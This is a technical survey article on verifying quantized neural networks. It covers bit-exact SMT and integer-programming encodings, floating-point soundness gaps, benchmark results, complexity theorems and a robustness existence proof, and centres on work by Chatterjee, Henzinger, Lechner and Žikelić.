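# Verifying and certifiably training quantized neural networks: the work of Krishnendu Chatterjee and his co-authors

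## Why a proof about the idealized network can fail on the device

Neural network verification means proving mathematically how a trained network behaves on every input in some range, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by learned numbers (the weights), adds the products and another learned number (the bias), applies a simple function (the activation function), and passes the result to the next layer. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values, the last layer holds one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

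Most verification methods treat a neural network's computation as arithmetic on exact real numbers. To save memory and energy on phones, cars and embedded chips, engineers often quantize the network, which means replacing its weights and the values that pass between its layers with small integers, typically of 4 to 8 bits. The device then rounds after every layer. The idealized network is the version that uses exact real numbers and never rounds, and the deployed network is the computation that the device carries out, with its own number format and rounding. A proof about the idealized network need not hold for the deployed one, so two papers from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) work on the integer network directly.

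### The two papers and Chatterjee's part in them

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) presents a faster way to check trained networks with a solver. It appeared at the artificial intelligence conference AAAI in 2021. Krishnendu Chatterjee is not one of its authors, but he later worked with the same three researchers and Daniela Rus of MIT on training networks that are easier to certify. He is the third of five authors on the resulting paper, *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at AAAI 2023.

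Chatterjee is linked to the earlier paper through its funding. Henzinger and colleagues and Lechner and colleagues both acknowledge European Research Council grant 863818 (FoRM-SMArt), which is his. The European Research Council's *ERC Consolidator Grants 2019 List of Principal Investigators* (2019) lists him beside that acronym, and ISTA's project page, *Formal Methods for Stochastic Models*, gives the grant number.

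The grant's subject is only distantly related to neural networks. Chatterjee, a professor at ISTA since 2014, works on game theory and computer-aided verification (ISTA, *Chatterjee Group*). When IST Austria (2019) announced the grant, he spoke of the need for faster algorithms to analyse increasingly complex models, by which he meant models that involve chance. A later progress report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, calls formal analysis necessary for systems "with guarantees" in safety-critical use, but it too is about stochastic systems. The papers themselves give the reasons for verifying quantized networks.

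Quantization is common. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, which is designed for 8-bit networks. Lechner and colleagues explain that small values make better use of memory bandwidth and caches, and that integer arithmetic needs less silicon and energy. They also discuss adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a network misclassify it. Changing each pixel by a few percent is enough to fool most modern image classifiers. A manufacturer who has proved that no such attack exists would want the proof to hold when the network runs on the chip.

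### What a quantized layer computes

Henzinger and colleagues define each neuron of a quantized layer by three steps.

1. Weighted sum plus bias, in whole numbers: x′ = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b.
2. Scaling and rounding down: x″ = ⌊x′ / 2ˢ⌋, where s is a fixed number for that neuron and the brackets mean "the largest whole number not above". In binary this amounts to shifting the digits s places to the right and dropping those that fall off.
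3. ReLU-N, an activation function that cuts values off at both ends: y = max(0, min(2ᴺ − 1, x″)).

Suppose a neuron A has two 4-bit inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are whole numbers from 0 to 15. It computes the sum 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 4, divides it by 4, rounds down, and limits the result to the range 0 to 15. At the input (6,6), the sum is 18 − 12 + 4 = 10. Dividing by 4 gives 2.5, which rounds down to an output of 2.

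Now let neuron A compute the score for one class, and let neuron C, identical except that its bias is 3, compute the score for another. At (6,6) the idealized scores are 2.5 for A and 2.25 for C, so A wins. The integer scores are both 2, and Lechner and colleagues break ties in favor of the class listed first. If C is listed first, the quantized network outputs C, while the idealized network with the same weights outputs A.

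Definitions of quantized networks differ in small details like these. In *How many bits does it take to quantize your neural network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) add the bias after the scaling step. They describe the rounding as towards zero but implement it as a right shift, and the two can differ for negative sums. For example, −5 divided by 4 becomes −1 when rounded towards zero but −2 when computed by a right shift. A bit-exact model has to match the device in every such detail.

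### What a verifier is supposed to establish

A classifier is robust at radius ε around an input if changing each input value by at most ε never changes the predicted class. With whole-number inputs, radius 1 around (6,5) covers nine points, where x₁ is 5, 6 or 7 and x₂ is 4, 5 or 6.

In the idealized network, A leads C by exactly 0.25 everywhere in that square, so a one-line proof shows that the network is robust there. In the integer network, A's score exceeds C's only where A's sum is a multiple of 4. Among the nine points, this is true only at (6,5), where the sum is 12 and the scores are 3 and 2. The other eight points are ties. If C is listed first, the network predicts A at the centre and C at all eight neighbours, so it is not robust. Listing A first makes it robust again. The property being proved must therefore specify how ties are handled. Researchers do not all use the same convention,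 and the condition that Giacobbe and colleagues encode counts a tie in favour of the original class.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a non-robust network as robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. Both properties are defined relative to a particular computation. The one-line proof above is sound for the idealized network but does not hold for the integer network with C first.

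Interval bounds give soundness with little computation. They are a lower and an upper limit on each neuron's value, computed from the limits on its inputs. For A in the same square, the sum is smallest when x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest, because x₂ has a negative weight, so the minimum is 3·5 − 2·6 + 4 = 7. The maximum is 3·7 − 2·4 + 4 = 17. Lechner and colleagues do the same calculation from the midpoint, where the sum is 12, with a spread of 3 + 2 = 5 on either side. Dividing by 4 and rounding down turns [7, 17] into [1, 4], and the cut-offs at 0 and 15 change nothing. It is enough to apply these steps to the two endpoints, because rounding down and cutting off never reverse the order of two numbers.

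C's sum lies in [6,16], and its output, like A's, lies in [1,4]. Because the two output intervals overlap, they cannot show that A beats C. Interval bounds cannot show this even for the idealized network, where A always wins, because they don't account for both neurons having the same inputs, x₁ and x₂. A verifier that uses only interval bounds is sound but often has to answer "unknown".

### How often the two networks disagree

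A and C are a toy example, built to disagree. Giacobbe and colleagues looked for the same effect in trained networks, but began with their own toy example, which shows that more bits do not always bring a network closer to safety. One path through it computes a score by halving the input, subtracting the result from 1 and multiplying by 3/2. For an input of 3/2, exact arithmetic gives 3/4, then 1/4, then a score of 3/8. Three binary digits after the point give the same values. With two, the score rounds down to 1/4. With one, the first value rounds down from 3/4 to 1/2, the second is then 1/2, and the score rounds down from 3/4 to 1/2. As precision falls, the score therefore drops from 3/8 to 1/4 and then rises to 1/2.

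With a decision boundary between 1/4 and 3/8, the two-digit network therefore assigns a different class from the other two. Around the input 3/2, with changes of up to 1, the two-digit version is open to attack while the one-digit and three-digit versions are robust. Around 9/2, with changes of up to 2, the two-digit version is robust and the other two are open to attack. Rounding to the nearest value instead of truncating does not help, since 5/16 then becomes 1/2 with one digit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three.

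For the measurement, they trained a classifier with 890 neurons on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, and quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits. They used Reluplex, a verifier for idealized networks, to check whether the real-valued version was robust at radius 1 or 2, and compared the result with a bit-exact check of each quantized version. Every run produced an answer for 244 of the 300 test images.

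| Bits | Idealized robust, quantized attackable | Idealized attackable, quantized robust | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% | 69.7% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% | 91.4% |

The 25% figure at 6 bits probably overstates the danger. The 6-bit network misclassifies more than a quarter of the images before any attack, compared with about 5% for the floating-point original. If those errors count as robustness failures, as the last two columns suggest, most of the 25% is lost accuracy, which an ordinary test would have caught. At 9 and 10 bits, 0.4% is one image in each direction. That is enough to make a claim of proof false, but it is little evidence of how common the problem is.

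In the same experiment, some images were robust at 7 bits but attackable at 9 and 10, while others were attackable at 7 bits and robust at 8. Robustness can therefore be non-monotonic in the number of bits even outside toy examples, although overall robust accuracy never fell as bits were added. At 9 and 10 bits, a fifth of the attacks found on the idealized network failed to fool the quantized one.

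Giacobbe and colleagues also examined a property other than robustness. They trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and computed the largest difference in prediction between two students who differ only in gender. This difference was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 at 6 bits, while the average test error barely changed.

### Floating point has the problem too

Ordinary 32-bit floating-point networks also round, though much more finely than 6-bit ones, and verifiers commonly don't account for it. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for inputs where this omission matters. They took images that MIPVerify, a verifier meant to be both sound and complete, had certified as robust, and dimmed each one until it could only just be certified. They then took the image within the permitted radius that was closest to being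 misclassified and randomly changed its pixels by about one part in five million until the predicted class changed.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets and on five standard ways of running the same network on a processor or graphics card, 320 cases in all. In 82 of them they found a counterexample to something the verifier had certified. Each implementation failed at least once on each dataset. Winograd's algorithm, a shortcut for computing convolutions, was the fastest and least precise of the five and accounted for 32 of the 82 failures. The results show that someone looking for a counterexample can find one, but they don't show how often a certified image in everyday use is unsafe, because these images were pushed to the very edge of what the verifier had certified.

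Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) generalized this point in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which means correct bounds on the exact real-valued output, from practical soundness, which means correct bounds on the deployed network's actual output. They proved that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for the standard methods of propagating bounds, including interval bounds. They also tested eight well-known verifiers on networks designed to behave differently in different computing environments, and every verifier certified behaviour that a deployment could violate. The networks' adversarial design matters less here than it would elsewhere, because a proof is meant to hold in the worst case.

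Much of the trouble comes from the order of addition. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so each addition is rounded, and changing the order can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A graphics card splits a long sum among many parallel units, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library, or how many images the card processes at once. In some settings it changes from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues found that interval bounds become practically sound if the verifier follows the exact order and rounding of a deterministic device, so this guarantee requires knowing the order.

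### What integers change

Integer addition does not round. As long as every intermediate sum fits into the register that holds it, 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 4 gives the same result on any chip, in any order of operations. If a sum does not fit, the order can matter. For example, if a register holds values only up to 15 and stays at 15 when a sum exceeds it, (10 + 8) − 6 gives 9, while 10 + (8 − 6) gives 12.

Designers avoid overflow by making the register wide enough. The product of two k-bit numbers needs up to 2k bits, and adding n such products needs about log₂ n + 1 more. An 8-bit layer that reads all 784 pixels of an MNIST image therefore needs 27 bits, and Henzinger and colleagues note that devices usually do these sums in 32-bit registers. Giacobbe and colleagues explicitly assume that no overflow occurs. Each layer then loses precision only in its scaling step, which follows a rule that a verifier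 can copy exactly. For much the same reason, Jia and Rinard suggest quantization as a solution to the problem they describe. If all weights and activations are multiples of fixed steps, and the steps are coarse enough, rounding the output to the nearest multiple removes any small errors the implementation introduced.

This helps verification because each input has one output, so there is a single function to prove things about, and the proof holds on every device that follows the same three steps. The verifier can also regroup the sums without changing the result. Giacobbe and colleagues regroup each long sum into a balanced tree when they give a network to a solver, because the solver handles that form better. In floating point, this regrouping could have changed the network they were trying to verify.

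## Encoding the integer network for a solver

A quantized network computes a fixed function on whole numbers, so a verifier can write that function as a logical formula and have a solver search for a counterexample. Giacobbe and colleagues did this in 2020 for networks with several bits per value. They used an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any choice of values makes a formula true. The theory here is the arithmetic of bit-vectors, which are fixed-length rows of bits that the solver treats as single variables. Bit-vector arithmetic has the same shifts and fixed widths as the device's arithmetic, so the formula can be bit-exact, meaning that it reproduces every rounding and cut-off.

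### The network and the negated claim as one formula

Neurons A and C from the earlier example are enough to show the construction. Suppose C comes first in the list of classes and so wins ties, and the claim is that A wins everywhere within radius 1 of (6,5). The verifier joins these conditions with "and":

1. Input range: 5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 7 and 4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 6.
2. Sums: a′ = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 4 and c′ = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 3.
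3. Rounding: a″ and c″ are a′ and c′ shifted two binary places to the right.
4. Cut-offs: a is 0 if a″ < 0, 15 if a″ > 15, and a″ otherwise. The same goes for c.
5. Negated claim: c ≥ a.

Conditions 2 to 4 copy the network, and condition 5 is the opposite of the property being verified. If the formula is satisfiable, the solver returns values that make it true, which are a counterexample. Here x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 6 is a counterexample, since both scores are then 2. If A comes first instead, condition 5 becomes c > a. C's sum is always one less than A's, so no input satisfies the formula and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This proves robustness, because the formula covers all nine inputs in the square. With ten classes, condition 5 becomes a chain of alternatives in which the first class beats the original one, or the second does, and so on.

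Given enough time, the solver always reaches one of the two answers, so the method is sound and complete. In practice, the solver often runs out of time. Boolector, the solver that Henzinger and colleagues used, begins with local search, which is fast and may find a counterexample but cannot show that none exists. If that fails, it turns to bit-blasting, which replaces every variable with its separate bits and every addition, multiplication and comparison with a circuit of logic gates. It then passes the circuit to a SAT solver, which works only with true and false. Wide sums and multiplications make large circuits, and every cut-off adds a branch.

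### Three simplifications

In the 2020 encoding, every neuron keeps both cut-offs and every sum gets enough bits for the worst case. Henzinger and colleagues first compute interval bounds for each neuron, as in the previous section, and use them to shrink the formula before the solver starts. Because the intervals always contain the true values, the smaller formula has the same answer as the original. The team preferred plain intervals to tighter shapes partly because ReLU-N's fixed ceiling limits how far an interval can grow, and its second bend makes straight-line approximations less effective.

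The first simplification removes cut-offs that can never apply. In the square around (6,5), A's sum lies in [7,17] and its rounded value in [1,4], so the rounded value can't fall below 0 or exceed 15. Condition 4 therefore reduces to a = a″, and both branches disappear. A neuron whose upper bound is at most 0 becomes the constant 0, one whose lower bound reaches the maximum becomes that maximum, and one whose interval crosses a single limit keeps only the cut-off at that limit.

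Both the AAAI paper and its technical report contain what must be a misprint in this rule. As printed, the verifier may drop both cut-offs when the upper bound is at least 0 and the lower bound is at most the maximum. With a maximum of 15, the interval [−3, 20] meets this condition, although both cut-offs can apply there. Every interval not covered by the first two cases would also meet it, so the three cases after it would never be used. The correct condition is that the lower bound is at least 0 and the upper bound is at most the maximum.

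The second simplification shortens the bit-vectors. A bit-vector has a fixed length whatever value it holds, and Giacobbe and colleagues had found that dropping the last bit of every variable halved the solver's runtime on average. Their encoding gives every sum the worst-case width from the previous section, which for A is 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 bits. If a sum's interval bounds are l and u, then 1 + log₂(max(|l|, |u|) + 1) bits, rounded up, are enough. For A's sum this is 1 + log₂ 18, or about 5.2, which rounds up to 6 bits.

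The third simplification reuses multiplications. With only a few bits per weight, the connections leaving a neuron often have equal or related weights. At 8 bits, if all weights are equally likely, two connections have the same weight about 0.4% of the time. A and C both need 3x₁, so the formula can compute it once. If a third neuron needs 6x₁, the formula can shift 3x₁ left by one bit, which takes far less work than a new multiplication. The full procedure, given in the technical report of Henzinger and colleagues, sorts the outgoing weights by absolute value, then checks whether each is zero, one, equal to an earlier weight, the negative of an earlier weight, or an earlier weight times a power of two. Only a weight that matches none of these gets its own multiplication.

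*Neural Model Checking* (2024) takes this idea further in its encoding for another solver, Bitwuzla. It replaces every multiplication with shifts and additions, so 3x₁ becomes x₁ shifted left by one bit, plus x₁. It also gathers the negative terms into a single subtraction, because negative numbers slowed Bitwuzla down considerably. A's sum would become (3x₁ + 4) − 2x₂.

### What the simplifications gained

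Henzinger and colleagues tested the new encoding on 6-bit classifiers for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. They describe the network as having 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. They used a separate batch of test images for each radius. The baseline was the 2020 encoding, which they ran with two SAT solvers, Lingeling and CaDiCaL. They ran the new encoding with CaDiCaL.

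| Dataset | Radius | Instances | Baseline, Lingeling | Baseline, CaDiCaL | New encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| MNIST | 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| MNIST | 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| MNIST | 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 87 | 2 | 44 | 76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 90 | 0 | 7 | 73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 43 | 0 | 1 | 27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

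The abstract gives the speed-up as "up to three orders of magnitude". Only the median runtimes against the Lingeling baseline improved that much, falling from 8,803 seconds to 5 on MNIST and from 6,927 to 4 on Fashion-MNIST. Part of this gain comes from the change of SAT solver. With CaDiCaL on both sides, the median fell from 2,798 seconds to 5 on MNIST, a factor of about 560, and from 3,105 to 4 on Fashion-MNIST, a factor of nearly 780. The means fell much less, from 3,931 seconds to 90 on MNIST and from 3,474 to 49 on Fashion-MNIST, because some instances still took a long time with the new encoding.

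All of these runtimes leave out runs that hit the time limit, so they cover different sets of instances for each method. On MNIST, the CaDiCaL baseline finished 115 instances, 92 of them at radius 1, while the new encoding finished 318 across all four radii. The speed-up would probably be larger on an identical set. The counts of solved instances don't have this problem, so they are the better evidence.

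Henzinger and colleagues then switched off one technique at a time on MNIST. With all techniques on, the solver finished 318 of the 391 instances. Without cut-off removal it finished 88, and without interval analysis 107. The other two techniques made little difference to the number finished, which was 316 without multiplication reuse and 315 without minimal widths. Leaving out minimal widths reduced the total runtime from 7.9 to 5.1 hours, although finishing three fewer instances may account for some of that.

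Their explanation involves Boolector's two stages, local search followed by bit-blasting. Shorter variables and shared products simplify the circuit for bit-blasting, but they also tie more variables to one another, which Henzinger and colleagues believe hampers the local search. They did not test this separately, but their results lend it some support. With the two minor techniques and no cut-off removal, 88 instances were solved, fewer than the 115 solved by the plain baseline with the same SAT solver. On this evidence, nearly all of the improvement comes from knowing in advance which cut-offs cannot apply.

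Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, apply an SMT solver to the network's source code instead of a mathematical description of it. They add "assume" instructions for the permitted inputs and "assert" instructions for the desired outputs, then run a software verifier on the program. They too compute intervals first, and they replace curved activation functions such as the sigmoid with lookup tables, so the method isn't limited to ReLU and similar functions. It can verify networks with hundreds of neurons in under an hour.

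### Integer programming

Integer linear programming looks for whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A quantized layer almost has this form already, and only the rounding and the cut-offs need extra work. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, gave each possible output of a neuron its own switch, a variable that is either 0 or 1. Since A's output lies in [1,4], it needs four switches, v₁ to v₄, which must add up to 1. The output is v₁ + 2v₂ + 3v₃ + 4v₄, and two inequalities tie the switches to the sum:

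4v₁ + 8v₂ + 12v₃ + 16v₄ ≤ 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 4 < 8v₁ + 12v₂ + 16v₃ + 20v₄

If v₂ is 1, for instance, the sum must lie between 8 and 11, the range in which A outputs 2. (The networks in the QVIP experiments round to the nearest integer, so their thresholds fall elsewhere.) Without interval bounds, A would need sixteen switches, so the bounds that removed cut-offs from the SMT formula also remove switches here.

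Zhang and colleagues compared their tool, QVIP, with the 2021 SMT verifier on the same 6-bit networks, allowing two hours per instance. The table gives the share of MNIST instances that each tool solved on a single processor thread, listing the SMT verifier first.

| Network | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-64-10 | 100% / 100% | 93.9% / 100% | 72.9% / 100% | 54.6% / 100% |
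| 784-100-10 | 83.7% / 100% | 22% / 97% | 4.2% / 94.8% | 0% / 80.8% |
| 784-64-32-10 | 42% / 98% | 6.1% / 85.7% | 0% / 43.8% | 0% / 20.4% |

On the instances that both tools solved, QVIP was usually at least about a hundred times faster. For the smallest network at radius 4, the SMT verifier took 4,800 seconds on the instances it solved, and QVIP took under 11 seconds on the same ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the many if-then-else branches slow the SMT solver down, and that Gurobi, the commercial optimizer behind QVIP, is better suited to these constraints.

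The success rates published in 2021 look as if they belong to a smaller network than the one the paper describes. The paper describes two hidden layers, and its parameter count of 52,650 fits that description. But Zhang and colleagues took the network in the first row from the benchmark that Henzinger and colleagues had published, and list it with one hidden layer. When Zhang and colleagues reran the SMT verifier on this network, they almost reproduced the published success rates. The same verifier did far worse on a network they trained themselves with the two hidden layers described in the 2021 paper.

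The difficult instances lie near the radius where robustness ends, because robustness is easy to prove at small radii and counterexamples are easy to find at large ones. On the 6-bit network with 100 hidden neurons, using 28 threads, QVIP solved 97% of instances at radius 2, 28% at radius 10 and 92% at radius 30.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, encode the rounding step more simply, without switches. If y is A's rounded value and is constrained to be an integer, then 4y ≤ 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 4 ≤ 4y + 3 determines it completely. Only the cut-offs still need switches. Their tool, EQV, also follows the number format of the widely used machine-learning framework PyTorch. In this format, scale factors need not be powers of two, and zero may correspond to a nonzero integer. QVIP and the 2021 verifier cover only simpler formats, so their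 proofs would not apply to the computation that a network quantized in PyTorch performs.

EQV also uses two methods that need less computation than the exact one. Interval-style bounds can prove robustness outright, as they do for many instances at small radii, or at least simplify the integer program. A gradient-guided search looks for counterexamples and finds them for many instances at large radii. Rounding has slope zero almost everywhere, which would normally leave the search without a direction, so EQV keeps the rounded values but computes the slopes as if there were no rounding.

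EQV and QVIP were each given 300 seconds per image to check 100 images on a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. At radius 4, EQV ran out of time on no images and QVIP on 30. At radius 8, EQV ran out of time on 2 and QVIP on all 100. Huang and colleagues offer these numbers for reference only, because the tools checked networks with the same layout but different weights and number formats. On a larger network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, EQV left 11% of images undecided at radius 4 and 82% at radius 8, even with 30 minutes per image. Computing the bounds and solving the integer program on 20 parallel threads improved the results by less than 10%.

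For an exact answer about a network of this size, integer programming is now a better choice than the 2021 encoding, and EQV is the obvious starting point if the network comes from PyTorch. Neither comparison included Bitwuzla, so a modern SMT solver might narrow the gap. Network size remains a limit for both approaches. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (November 2026), Debbas, Goubault and Putot still cited QVIP and EQV as the recent exact methods based on integer programming, and judged that these and the SMT methods struggle to scale.

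### Bounding the gap between the two networks

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) defines a separate verification problem, which is to prove that the quantized network's output differs from the original's by less than a chosen bound for every input within a given radius. A small bound does not by itself make either network robust. But if the bound holds for every class and the original network's winning class always leads by more than twice the bound, a robustness proof for the original network also applies to the quantized one.

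Computing an interval for each network separately and subtracting can overestimate the gap between their scores. For A in the square around (6,5), the idealized score lies in [1.75, 4.25] and the integer score in [1, 4], so subtraction allows a gap of up to 3.25. The actual gap never exceeds 0.75, because the two scores come from the same input and differ only by what rounding removes. QEBVerif therefore tracks the difference from layer to layer, using either intervals or linear expressions, which are slower but usually tighter. If the resulting bounds are too loose to prove the required limit, QEBVerif encodes both networks as one mixed-integer program and solves it exactly. Zhang, Song and Sun tested it on networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, quantized to between 4 and 10 bits.

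Debbas and colleagues propose a different first stage. They describe each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. The resulting shape, a zonotope, shows which neurons rise and fall together. They handle rounding and clipping in one step, which adds one new unknown per neuron instead of two. A "constrained" version adds linear inequalities that rule out impossible combinations, but it requires solving linear programs.

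They compared both versions with QEBVerif's linear-expression method at 6, 8 and 10 bits on ten ACAS Xu networks, which give collision-avoidance advice to aircraft. The table shows the average width of the resulting error intervals, where narrower is better.

| Radius | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, linear expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
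| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The constrained zonotopes were tighter at radii 3 and 6, and the older method was tighter from 13 upwards. At 10 bits, though, the older method was already slightly tighter at radius 6, with 2.8 against 3.7. The constrained version was faster at every radius except 26, and the plain version took only a few milliseconds. All the tests used regions around a single input point, and they left out QEBVerif's exact second stage, which is slower but can tighten its bounds.

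At radius 19, the widths of both zonotope versions changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits. Finer quantization should bring the two networks closer together, so the widths at that radius mostly measure slack in the analysis rather than rounding error.

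## How hard verification is, and whether a robust network exists

Exact solvers run out of time as integer networks grow. In the 2021 paper that presents their encoding, Henzinger and colleagues also examined whether a better algorithm could avoid this. They proved that one version of the verification problem is harder for quantized networks than for idealized ones, but an ordinary robustness check is a different version.

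Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory they need as the problem statement gets longer. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Here "short", "quickly" and "modest" all mean bounded by a fixed power of the statement's length. Every NP problem is also in PSPACE, and most researchers believe PSPACE is the larger class. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. For an idealized network and a property made of linear inequalities, deciding whether any input violates the property is NP-complete.

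### The 2021 theorem

Henzinger and colleagues proved that the same question is PSPACE-hard for quantized networks. Their result assumes that the property may be any formula that combines the outputs bit by bit, using "and", "or", "not" and equality, and that the problem statement gives the bit-width in binary. The binary encoding matters because a width of 1,073,741,824 takes only 31 binary digits to write, so a short problem statement can describe a network in which every value is over a billion bits long.

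The proof translates quantified Boolean formulas into verification problems. These formulas are statements about true-or-false variables, each introduced by "for every" or "there is", and deciding whether such a statement is true is PSPACE-complete. For example, "for every x₁ there is an x₂ equal to it" has one "for every" variable and therefore two cases to check. The translation uses two-bit vectors for this statement, with one bit per case, where 1 means true and 0 means false.

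1. x₁ becomes the vector 01, because it is 0 in one case and 1 in the other.
2. x₂ may depend on x₁, so an input to the network can supply any two bits for it. Here the right choice is 01.
3. The property compares the two vectors bit by bit, with 1 for each match. The result is 11, so the statement is true in both cases.

Swapping the quantifiers changes the statement to "there is an x₂ that equals every x₁". This x₂ must have the same value in both cases, so its vector is 00 or 11. Comparing these with x₁'s vector, 01, gives 10 or 01. The statement is false because it would need 11 to be true.

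With k "for every" variables there are 2ᵏ cases, and a single comparison of 2ᵏ-bit vectors checks them all. The vectors are too long to write into the formula, so the network must build them. It starts from a vector of ones, which the property can enforce by requiring that the first bit is 1 and that every 1 is followed by another 1. The rounding step, which shifts bits to the right, then produces the other patterns. For example, shifting 1111 by one and two places gives 0111 and 0011. Their difference is 0100, and adding a copy of that shifted by two places gives 0101, the vector for one of two "for every" variables. Each variable needs at most 2k + 4 neurons, so the network stays small even though its numbers are 2ᵏ bits long.

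### Where the extra difficulty comes from

In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) worked out which combinations of network and property are harder to verify. They distinguish networks whose weights are already stored in the device's number format from networks whose weights are exact fractions, with the format specified separately.

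| Network | Linear properties | Bitwise properties |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Format given separately: fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Format given separately: floating point, constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Format given separately: any floating point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

(NEXPTIME is defined like NP, but its certificates and the time to check them may be exponentially long.)

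The description of an already quantized network contains full-width numbers, so it is at least as long as one of them. A counterexample is therefore short relative to the description, and running the network once is enough to check it. If the number format is given separately, a few digits can specify numbers of exponential length, and a counterexample may be too long to count as a short certificate.

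PSPACE is still enough for fixed-point numbers, because a procedure can process them one bit at a time from right to left, as people do when adding long numbers on paper. It stores only the position, the carries, and its guesses about rounding and which neurons are active. The size of the carries depends on the weights but not on the bit width. Floating-point addition must first line up numbers with different exponents, which would require storing as many bits as the exponents differ by. A constant exponent width limits this difference. If the exponent width isn't constant, the exact complexity remains open.

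The two groups disagree about the source of the difficulty. Henzinger and colleagues point out that deciding whether a bitwise formula on its own can be satisfied is in NP, and conclude that "the additional hardness really comes from the quantized neural networks". Alsmann and colleagues reply that the added hardness is "not due to quantisation" but to the richer language for properties.

The jump from NP to PSPACE requires the network, the bitwise property and the binary-coded width together. A purely bitwise formula never relates one bit position to another, so the network's shifts and carries must supply those links. The property language matters too, because verifying the same networks stays in NP when the properties are linear. But bitwise properties alone are not enough, since the results of Alsmann and colleagues for already quantized networks put verification with those properties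 in NP as well.

An ordinary 8-bit robustness check compares class scores, which takes only linear inequalities, and its numbers are 8 bits long, so it has neither the bitwise property nor the binary-coded width. A counterexample for an MNIST image fits into 784 bytes, and one run of the network confirms it. The check is therefore in NP, as it is for an idealized network. Henzinger and colleagues caution that their property language can express more than the combinations of linear inequalities that are usual in practice, but they still offer the theorem as part of the reason why solvers can't handle quantized networks as large as idealized ones. The theorem can't explain the results on their own benchmarks, which were robustness checks on 6-bit networks.

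Another remark in their paper explains the gap better. The output of an idealized ReLU neuron, which replaces negative values with 0, has two straight pieces. Once a solver has chosen a piece for every neuron, it can solve the rest of the problem quickly with linear programming. The output of a quantized neuron is a staircase with up to 256 levels at 8 bits, so linear programming helps much less.

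Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantized networks are feasible with no asymptotic overhead over existing real-valued solvers, which is too optimistic as a forecast of runtimes. Two NP-complete problems can be translated into each other in polynomial time, but one may still be far harder in practice. With 784 pixels and radius 1, there can be up to 3⁷⁸⁴ (about 10³⁷⁴) inputs to rule out.

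The type of network can also raise the complexity, even when the numbers have few bits. In *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) studied graph neural networks, whose inputs are graphs of any size. If the layers can sum over the whole graph, verification is NEXPTIME-complete or coNEXPTIME-complete, depending on the question.

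### A robust network for one-dimensional data

These results concern checking an already trained network. Lechner and colleagues also asked whether a robust quantized network exists, and proved that one does when each input is a single number and any two data points are at least 2ε apart. For a dataset D and k-bit numbers, the number of neurons grows at most in proportion to |D| · ⌈ε · 2ᵏ + 1⌉, where |D| is the number of data points and the brackets mean rounding up. The second factor reflects how many representable inputs lie within ε of each point.

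In this theorem, robustness covers changes of less than ε, whereas the definition used so far also includes changes of exactly ε. Under the earlier definition, no classifier could be robust at two points exactly 2ε apart with different labels, because their midpoint, at distance ε from each, would need both labels.

The proof builds a lookup table that lists every representable input near each data point, along with the label it should receive. For each listed input x, the proof adds a gadget of five neurons whose combined value is meant to be 1 when the network's input z equals x and 0 otherwise. The network multiplies each gadget's value by the label for x and adds the results.

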